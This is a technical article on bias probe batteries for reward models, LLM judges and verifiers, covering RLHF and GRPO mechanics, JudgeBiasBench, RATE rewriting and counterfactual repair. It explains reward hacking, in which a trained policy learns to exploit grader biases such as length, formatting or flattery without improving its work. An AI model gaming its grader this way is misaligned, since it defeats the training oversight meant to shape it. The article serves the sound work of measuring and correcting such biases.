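# Bias Probe Batteries for Reward Models and Verifiers

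## Graders in AI training and what it means for one to be biased

A bias probe battery is a set of controlled tests for an automatic grader, the program or model that scores a language model's answers during training. Each test changes one thing that should not affect the score, such as the answer's length, how confident it sounds, or a remark about who wrote it. If the score changes, the test has found a bias. Such biases matter because the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce whatever scores highly. If bold headings raise the score slightly, the policy will eventually produce more of them, whether or not they help readers.

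A grader may be a reward model, a judge, or a verifier. A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers and returns a number. A judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in writing. A verifier only passes or fails an answer, usually by checking it against a reference answer or a set of tests.

### How a score becomes training

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm,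 to adjust the fine-tuned model to raise the reward model's score. This last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so any quirk of the reward model became part of the training signal.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j is

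P(i > j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded pairs, which amounts to finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. Only the gap between scores matters; adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

If two equally good answers are each worth 2.0 and the reward model adds 0.5 to one for its bold headings, the model gives the formatted answer a probability of σ(0.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.607), or about 0.62, of being preferred. A plain answer has to be half a point better to get the same score. A correctly fitted model can still have this bonus, because if raters chose the formatted answer 62 times in 100 at equal quality, a correct fit would produce a gap of about 0.5.

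In use, though, the answer with the higher score is always chosen, not chosen with probability 0.62. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an N as high as 60,000 in one experiment, but 16 is enough to show the effect. Suppose the grader favors bold headings, one answer in ten has them, and the answers are otherwise equal. The chance that at least one of the 16 has headings is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81, so selection raises the share of answers with headings from 10% to about 81% without changing the policy.

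Reinforcement learning does change the policy. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a learned reward model as the grader. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), the grader scores each one, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

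Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group receives the same bonus, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. A bias therefore affects training only through features that vary among answers to the same question.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check of whether the output is correct. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one family of open models was built. In that work, a correct answer received a reward of 10 and any other answer received 0. For school mathematics, a program extracted the final number and compared it with the answer key. For instructions with a testable constraint, a small function checked whether the output met it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier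 mistakes, also uses the term "verifier" for programs that run code against unit tests and for language models that compare an answer with a reference. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, popularized combining such rewards with the training algorithm GRPO.

A verifier that gives pass/fail rewards can be wrong in two ways, even though such rewards have a reputation for being hard to game. It can reject a right answer (a false negative), as when a program that compares strings rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2", or it can accept a wrong answer (a false positive). Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. With an accurate verifier, the mean reward, counting a pass as 1, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, all three accepted answers get +1.29.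 The update then reinforces the wrong answer as much as each right one, and it reinforces the right ones less than it would with an accurate verifier.

### Bias, error and noise

People call a grader biased for failings that have little in common. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, who built a test set called JudgeBiasBench, separate them with a formal definition. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of answers R and a context C, which covers everything else in front of it. Let Q stand for how well each answer does the task. Ideally the verdict depends on that alone:

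J(I, R, C) = f(Q)

In practice answers also differ in attributes Z that have nothing to do with the task, such as tone, wordiness or layout, and the context may contain stray cues:

J(I, R, C) = f(Q, Z, C)

The judge is biased when changes in Z or C systematically shift its verdict while Q stays fixed. The same definition applies to a reward model's score or a verifier's pass-or-fail result. The program that rejects "0.5" is biased because notation belongs to Z unless the question requires a fraction.

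That last condition requires someone to decide what belongs to Q and what to Z, because the equations don't specify this. Bold headings, for example, do nothing for an arithmetic answer but may help a reader through a long set of instructions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) handles this by stating a target for each feature before testing it. Its target for length is only that wordiness alone should never lead a reward model to score an incorrect answer above a correct one, not that the model should be indifferent to length in general.

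Error differs from bias in that the grader gets Q itself wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a judge that prefers the answer "The square root of 36 is 7", which is backed by the claim that 7 times 7 is 36. The judge has failed at arithmetic, and flattery and formatting play no part. Earlier benchmarks classed such cases as biases, under names like "fallacy-oversight bias". Zhou and colleagues object that this confuses the limits of a judge's ability with its preferences. The distinction matters in practice because error and bias need different fixes. A stronger model or an answer key fixes the arithmetic, but a judge that can do the sum may still favour the more confident answer.

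Each judge compares the same pair of answers twice, first without a misleading cue and then with one. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of its initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. Counting only these verdicts keeps the judge's ordinary errors out of the rate, but it also excludes the pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, which may well be the ones where it relied most on style because it lacked knowledge.

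A judge may return different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next, so some verdicts will flip after any edit, even one that had no effect. Flips caused by noise should go both ways about equally. Zhou and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether the flips go mostly one way. If b verdicts go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. For an edit that flips 80 verdicts, a split of 42 to 38 gives 0.11, which looks like noise, while a split of 60 to 20 gives 19, well above the threshold.

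Training can absorb a good deal of noise. Write ρ⁺ for a verifier's false positive rate and ρ⁻ for its false negative rate, and suppose that its mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one 1 − ρ⁻, so the gap between them, Gupta and Joshi explain, shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J here is a number, unrelated to the judge J above. With 10% false positives (ρ⁺) and 20% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the signal is weaker but points the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who knows the two rates can restore the signal on average by subtracting ρ⁺ from the reward and dividing by J. In this example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers 0.

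Numerical scores behave similarly. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward, and selecting harder for score never makes the answers worse. This result assumes that the noise is normally distributed or tightly bounded. In their experiments, the true score rose and then fell as optimization continued, so such noise cannot fully explain the results.

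Bias breaks the assumption these results share, because a biased grader's mistakes depend on a feature of the answer that the policy can often learn to produce. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic mistake, but not a random one. More samples average out noise but make a bias easier to learn. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through flaws in the grader without doing the task any better.

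Error falls somewhere between the two. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 will teach the policy a wrong answer to that question, and perhaps to others where the judge has the same gap, but answering "7" won't earn reward on unrelated questions. A confident tone, by contrast, can be added to any answer. The distinction isn't sharp, because if a judge cannot follow long derivations and tends to accept them, a policy could learn to write long derivations. The judge's lack of ability would then work like a bias.

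### Four families of bias

Zhou and colleagues sort twelve biases into four families. One question, whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, can illustrate all four. A judge has a surface-style bias if it picks the wrong answer because that answer opens with "Undoubtedly". It has a context bias if it picks the wrong answer after reading in its prompt that 90% of people think that answer is better, even though the answers themselves are unchanged. It has a presentation-order bias if swapping the two answers changes which one it picks. It has an identity bias if adding "I am a woman" to the front of the right answer makes it stop picking that answer.

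Some bias tests apply only to certain kinds of grader. For example, swapping the order of two answers cannot affect a reward model that scores each answer separately.

Papers can also use the same name for different features. For Zhou and colleagues, sycophancy includes telling a user that they are absolutely correct when they wrongly believe that 0.11 is the larger number. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates sycophancy with an answer about the benefits of exercise that praises the user for an insightful question. The first answer endorses a falsehood and the second only flatters the user, so a grader could easily be biased toward one kind of answer but not the other.

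### What a battery consists of

The word "probe" has a second meaning in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. There, a linear probe is a direction in a network's internal activations that tracks some feature. Fein and colleagues compute one by taking the difference between a reward model's average activations on wordy answers and on concise ones, then use it to repair the model. From here on, "probe" always means a test of a grader's response to one feature, and "activation direction" means the direction inside the network.

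Such a test needs a feature, a perturbation that introduces or strengthens it, and a control that keeps other differences out. It also needs a metric and a standard of comparison that defines what the grader should have done. Three probes from the works above make quite different choices for these five parts.

| Part | Jargon (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Majority opinion (Zhou and colleagues) | Length (Fein and colleagues) |
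|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Needless technical terms | A claim that most people favour one answer | Wordiness |
| Perturbation | A language model rewrites the answer with more jargon | A line in the judge's prompt backs the worse answer | A language model expands a correct answer |
| Control | The plain version is also a rewrite, so both carry traces of rewriting | Both answers stay word for word the same | The question and the correctness of the answer stay fixed |
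| Metric | How often the grader prefers the jargon, and how often it disagrees with people | Share of correct verdicts that turn wrong | Change in how often the correct answer outscores an incorrect one |
| Standard | Majority vote of three human raters | The original human preference | The known solution to a mathematics problem |

The control is the easiest part of a probe to get wrong. An answer rewritten to add jargon may also become longer or vaguer, or lose a fact, and the grader may be responding to any of these changes. Researchers call two answers meant to differ in only one feature a counterfactual pair, though the answers may differ in other features too. Adding a line to the judge's prompt leaves the answer unchanged and so avoids this problem, but that method cannot test for jargon, which has to be in the answer itself.

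A grader's measured bias depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose a grader picks the longer of two answers 60% of the time. If the standard is strict indifference to length, which would mean picking the longer answer half the time, the grader has a bias of ten percentage points. Bharadwaj and colleagues would instead compare the grader with people. If people also pick the longer answer 60% of the time, they would find no excess preference for length, although the grader and the raters might still disagree about which pairs have a better longer answer. Checking the grader against a known solution avoids relying on raters' tastes, but is possible only for questions that have one.

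## Rewriting an answer to change one feature, and comparing the grader with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how graders respond to five features common in text from language models: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 queries for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. Sycophancy requires an opinion to agree with, so they generated queries that express one, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and 22 generated ones, because vagueness is clearly a flaw in an answer to a scientific question.

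OpenAI's GPT-4o answered every query and then rewrote each answer into two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less. The graders chose between the two versions, and so did three people per pair.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

Comparing the original answer with a single rewrite can mislead, though it would be simpler, because the rewrite may change other features too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with a feature that should not affect a reward model's score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One that opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars"), it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6.

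Comparing the original with the rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. When GPT-4o revised the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Neither rewrite has typos, so typos can't affect the difference.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) applies this to a whole set of answers. Write R for the reward model's score and Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that adds the feature; Re(·, 0) removes it. For answers that start without the feature, the estimated effect is the average of

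R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

This estimate doesn't use the original answer's score. It stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues raised the share of typos, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

The proof that the estimate is right on average needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. The side effects must also change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If the feature is length, a reward model that deducts more for typos in long answers would violate this second assumption.

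Some of the rewriting instructions in the five-feature battery don't fit the assumption about direction well. The length instructions are symmetrical, asking for a longer or shorter answer with nothing else changed. For vagueness, one instruction asks for a broad overview of many aspects of the topic, and the reverse asks for more depth on the most relevant aspect, so the specific version covers fewer topics as well as being more precise. In the example pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points while the specific one is prose, so a grader biased towards lists might choose the vague answer for its layout. For structure, the printed reverse instruction is to remove agreeable language, which is identical to the one for sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if it isn't, the "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

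Length is hard to isolate even with symmetrical instructions. In the paper's example, the lengthened answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the link between length and reward is partly due to added information like this. A grader that prefers the longer version may therefore be partly right.

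### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair, let Δs be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the version with less. With N pairs,

Skew rate = (pairs with Δs > 0) / N

Miscalibration rate = (pairs where the grader's choice differs from the human majority's) / N

A judge gives no scores, so its stated choice takes the place of the sign of Δs.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took answers with a feature such as bold text, lists or emojis, removed that feature, and expected an unbiased grader to pick each version about half the time. That's reasonable if the feature makes no difference to the reader, but jargon does. People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, against 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models are therefore almost unbiased by the 50% standard, even though they chose jargon about 27 points more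 often than people did. For list structure, the reward models' rate of 89.5% is far from 50%, but people's rate was about the same.

The human rate is therefore the better target for skew, but a grader can match it and still disagree with people on individual pairs. Suppose ten pairs each contain a long (L) and a short (S) version of an answer, and people and two graders choose as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Skew | Miscalibration |
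|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | L | L | L | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | 30% | |
| Grader A | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | S | S | S | 50% | 20% |
| Grader B | S | S | L | L | L | S | S | S | S | S | 30% | 40% |

Grader A picks the long answer more often than people do but disagrees with them on only two pairs. Grader B picks the long answer exactly as often as people do but disagrees with them on four. A grader that always picked the short answer would disagree with people on three pairs, one fewer than Grader B.

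Miscalibration therefore needs a baseline too. If a grader picks the amplified version at rate m, people pick it at rate h, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on a share of pairs equal to

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

For Grader B this is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so its 40% is hardly better than chance.

Both rates also ignore the size of Δs. A grader that slightly prefers the long version in 60 pairs and strongly prefers the short one in 40 has a skew of 60%, even though length lowers its score on average. RATE's proof is about average scores and doesn't carry over to counts of wins, because side effects that cancel out on average can still decide which version wins a particular pair.

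### What the graders and people chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. Miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness and jargon and about 15% for structure.

If the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 48% of pairs for jargon, where m = 0.475 and h = 0.209. The reward models did no better than that, so their judgments of which answers benefit from jargon seem unrelated to people's. For structure, where both rates are near 90%, unrelated choices would disagree on only about 19% of pairs. Much of the apparently good result for structure therefore arises because both the models and people nearly always pick the list.

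The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, so a finding that graders are sycophantic would apply only to the judges here.

On length, the reward models had a skew of 60.1%, against 33.7% for people. The reward models' skew is only ten points above indifference, which fits a claim by Reber and colleagues that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact. They compared RATE with the naive method of subtracting the average score of short answers from that of long ones. The naive method gave much larger effects, because long answers in a dataset tend to differ from short ones in other ways. The 26-point gap with people comes mostly from people's dislike of the longer rewrites, so reward models can respond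 weakly to length and still differ from people. Batteries that use other standards may give different results on length.

### Three raters, 100 pairs and majority taste

Paid workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the research platform Prolific, rated the pairs for four of the five features. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so the researchers rated those pairs themselves. They knew what the probe was for, which makes the human standard for vagueness the least independent of the five.

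The paper also measures how well the raters agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and leaving out ties and three-way splits. The averages were 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon, 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three raters tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%, so the raters agreed no more than coin tosses would on sycophancy and length.

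As a group, the raters leaned toward the shorter versions, so the human skew of 33.7% reflects a real preference. But which pairs make up that 33.7% may be largely chance, which no grader can predict, so even an ideal grader would show high miscalibration on length against these labels. A smaller problem is that the raters tied or had no majority on 15 of the 100 sycophancy pairs, and the miscalibration formula as printed counts such pairs as votes for the less agreeable version.

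With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 14 points. The judges' excess of 25 to 35 points on sycophancy is well outside that 14-point margin, as are the reward models' gaps on length and jargon. The reward models' small shortfall on sycophancy could be due to chance. All four reward models learned from the same preference data, so their results are not independent confirmations.

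More raters would reduce the noise but wouldn't settle whether majority taste is the right standard. If it were, people's fondness for lists would excuse almost any degree of preference for lists in a grader. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a format preference that people share can do damage in training, because adding formatting is easier for a policy than improving content. Sycophancy is harder still to compare because the opinions in the queries were generated. The raters were reading flattery addressed to someone else, and a user who held the opinion might have liked it better. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by testing agreement with mistaken users on questions with known answers.

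### Preference data as a source of bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of the biases in Skywork-Reward-Preference, the collection of about 80,000 preference pairs used to train the four reward models. In the 2,500 pairs they examined, when only one of the two answers had list structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%.

They also measured the correlation between having more of a feature and winning. At +1, the answer with more of the feature always won, and at −1 it always lost. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation averaged −0.12 across the five features for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People mildly disliked these features when they stood out, while the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with more of them.

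People didn't choose most of the preferred answers in the training data, although the paper calls them "human-chosen". Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who assembled the collection, report in *Skywork-Reward* that people labelled about 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 about 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, the remaining 73%. They noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger models, suspected a bias, and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. The imbalance in the data may therefore come largely from ArmoRM's bias, passed on to graders trained on its labels. The collection also includes about 8,500 pairs designed to counter biases such as the preference for length, but they evidently didn't remove that preference.

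Answers with lists may have been better in other ways, so an imbalance doesn't prove that lists caused the choices. To test the causal link, Zhang and colleagues took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and deleted every pair containing the format in question. A reward model trained on the rest preferred the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other did not.

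| Share of biased pairs added | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the deletion, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from because the two answers differed only in format, and the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the experiment shows that a bias too rare to notice in a summary of the data can dominate a grader's choices between otherwise equal answers. The first row also shows that a lean toward bold text remained even when the training data contained no bold text. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists from a fuller version of the data removed 57% of it, and the resulting reward model did worse on general tests.

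A preference label records which answer won but not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example without human raters. Google's Gemma model labelled preferences using Anthropic's Claude constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to these labels nevertheless gave sycophancy a positive weight. The proposed remedy is to constrain training so that it can never give a positive weight to a behaviour listed as undesirable. This works only for behaviours that someone has already listed.

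### Repairing a grader with more rewritten pairs

If training on biased pairs can give a reward model a bias, training on pairs with the opposite preference might remove it. Counterfactual data augmentation is based on this idea. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the label, so the answer without the feature was still the preferred one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in.

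Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. However, there were large differences between features.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
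| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The intervals may be too wide, because they treat the results before and after as separate samples even though the graders judged the same pairs both times. On length, the repaired models chose the longer version much less often but agreed with people hardly any more than before. The raters also agreed little with each other on length, which may have limited how much the models' agreement with them could improve.

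A plausible cause of the apparent losses on structure and sycophancy is that every new pair puts the feature in the losing answer. Training therefore pushes the reward model away from the feature, whatever its starting preference. The models already matched people on structure and were slightly below them on sycophancy, so the push went too far on these two features. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the feature might prevent this.

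The training pairs also lack the control that RATE provides. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer but not the chosen one, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to any text GPT-4o has rewritten. The battery wouldn't reveal this, because both answers in each test pair are rewrites.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, came closer to separating length from content. They sampled about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers at a different length with the same meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these substitutions reversed a reward model's choice. About 47% of the pairs met this criterion, though the figure would presumably be lower in a sample that wasn't selected for longer preferred answers. For training, they used the pairs that had flipped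 and pairs in which both answers had about the same length but one had worse content. Length doesn't help identify the better answer in those pairs, so the reward model has to learn from other features.

They then tested the reward models on human comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer. Fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, left accuracy at 24.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did reduce their models' length skew with LoRA, so the method doesn't always fail. Kim and colleagues report that fine-tuning preserved general performance, but their original model scored only 48.6% on RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%, so there was little performance to preserve.

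Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs may not be the best use of them. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to help find activation directions for features such as length and confidence. It then reduced the weight that the reward model's final layer gives to those directions and left the rest of the model unchanged. The paper compared this edit with fine-tuning, using a test set of human choices that go against length and formatting. One reward model built on Mistral-7B scored 20.3% at first, 35.3% after fine-tuning on rewritten pairs and 56.1% after the edit. For InternLM2-7B, the scores were 50.7%, 48.2% and 69.6%. The comparison comes from the team that proposed the edit, and this kind of test set can't detect overcorrection, because a grader that always chose the shorter, plainer answer would do very well on it.

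## Attaching a misleading cue to the worse answer

When a pair consists of two rewrites of the same answer, the choice between them is largely a matter of taste. Zhou and colleagues instead took pairs in which people had already preferred one answer, and gave the other answer a feature that might mislead a grader. A preference for the cue that is only strong enough to break ties will leave most verdicts on such pairs unchanged, so the test mainly detects biases that can override a difference in quality.

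### How JudgeBiasBench builds its pairs

The pairs in JudgeBiasBench come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of human-labelled comparisons. The researchers sampled 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. Except in the length test, they skipped pairs whose worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so that length would not interfere. In the examples below, the better answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11.

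| Group | Biases | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface style | Length, authority, formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one | The worse answer cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)" |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | The answers stay the same, but the judge's prompt gains a line | "Wait, wait, wait" appears between the better answer and the worse one, as if the second were a correction |
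| Order | Position | The worse answer moves from second place to first | The judge reads "0.11 > 0.9" before "0.9 > 0.11" |
| Identity | Gender, race | The better answer gains a prefix | "I am black. 0.9 > 0.11" |

The identity tests reverse the usual arrangement. They put the cue on the better answer, to see whether the grader marks it down.

Adding a cue can accidentally change which answer is better. In a related training set, GPT-4o's well-formatted reply to "I want to argue with you" was a useful guide to productive debate, and better than the answer people had preferred. To catch such cases in the test set, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every rewritten or prefixed pair and kept only those where it agreed with the original human choice. They did not filter the context and order sets. In all, 4,504 of the 6,000 pairs remained.

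### Counting overturned verdicts

The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of a grader's correct verdicts that the cue overturns. Suppose a grader is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and adding the cue makes 20 of those 80 verdicts wrong and 5 of the 20 initially wrong verdicts right. The BSR is 20/80 = 25%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. The BSR excludes the 20 initial mistakes because the cue cannot have caused them, so it does not count the five corrections.

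*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier battery, CALM, which also covers twelve biases but mostly needs no labels. Its robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added. The judge above would score 75%. A second judge that also started with 80 pairs right, then got 12 of those wrong and 13 others right once the cue was added, would score 75% too, although its accuracy rose by a point and its bias sensitivity rate is only 15%. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% on every cue except order.

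*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 handwritten pairs covering six types of bias. The better answer in each pair is labeled, but there is no version of the pair without the cue, so a judge's low accuracy may only mean that it can't tell which answer is better. That explanation is less likely when accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing, as with Llama 2 Chat 70B, which got none of its 34 length judgments right. Those judgments apparently come from 17 pairs shown in both orders. Each type has so few pairs that a single pair can change a judge's accuracy on that type by six to eight percentage points.

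### Eleven judges and seven reward models

Zhou and colleagues ran JudgeBiasBench on eleven judges and seven reward models. They gave the reward models only the 3,004 pairs on style and identity, because the context and order tests need a grader that reads both answers in one prompt. The table shows eight of the eighteen graders. Its last column is the change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the two flip columns.

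| Grader | Accuracy without cue | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | −4.9 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | −4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | −20.0 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama), reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 |
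| Skywork-V2 (Qwen), reward model | 80.3% | 11.4% | 270 | 200 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct RM, reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | −14.2 |

The newest of the eighteen, Kimi K2 and the two Skywork-V2 models, date from July 2025. By October 2026 much stronger models were in use, so these rates are weak evidence about the judges a laboratory would choose now.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to a model's sensitivity to cues. The Llama 3.1 Instruct reward model and the Llama version of Skywork-V2 are equally accurate without cues, but cues overturn about twice as many of the Llama 3.1 Instruct model's correct verdicts. The cues also shrank the average score gap between the better and the worse answer by 36% for the Llama 3.1 Instruct model and by 7% for Skywork-V2. Skywork-V2 did much better than an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size, which had a rate of 20.6%. Zhou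 and colleagues credit Skywork-V2's larger and cleaner preference data for the improvement.

They also suggest that fine-tuning a model to be a judge may make it rely more on surface features, because specialized judges such as Prometheus did badly. Selene, another specialized judge, is a counterexample in their own figures. Its rate is 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is built on, when that model is only prompted to judge. The worst specialized judges may have done badly just because they are built on weaker models.

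Even the best graders were vulnerable to some cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed only 3.1% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer cited an invented authority, but 19.5% when it carried a claim about majority opinion and 22.1% when it had attractive formatting. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 66% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer was longer.

A rate of 10% or 11% doesn't necessarily mean that cues pull a grader toward worse answers. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right. For the Llama version of Skywork-V2, the split was 288 to 243, which is just short of significant on McNemar's test (3.65, against a threshold of 3.84). A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so random variation between runs can't explain these flips. Either rewriting both answers changed something else that the model responds to,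 or the model sometimes marked an answer down for having the cue. Pooling the results may also obscure real biases, since this model's rates were 20.4% for formatting and 21.1% for race.

### The order of two answers

In the order test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 83.0% of the pairs when the better answer came first. On the bandwagon pairs, it was right on only 57.4% before the researchers added any cue. Both sets are unfiltered samples from the same source, so the higher score probably comes largely from a preference for whichever answer comes first. When the answers swapped places, 52.8% of its correct verdicts became wrong. It was therefore right in both orders on only about 39% of the pairs (0.83 × (1 − 0.528)), compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

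This test can detect only a preference for the first answer. A judge that preferred the second answer would do badly before the swap and improve after it, and the bias sensitivity rate ignores improvements. A preference for the first answer may also hide the effect of the "wait, wait, wait" line, which pushes the judge toward the second.

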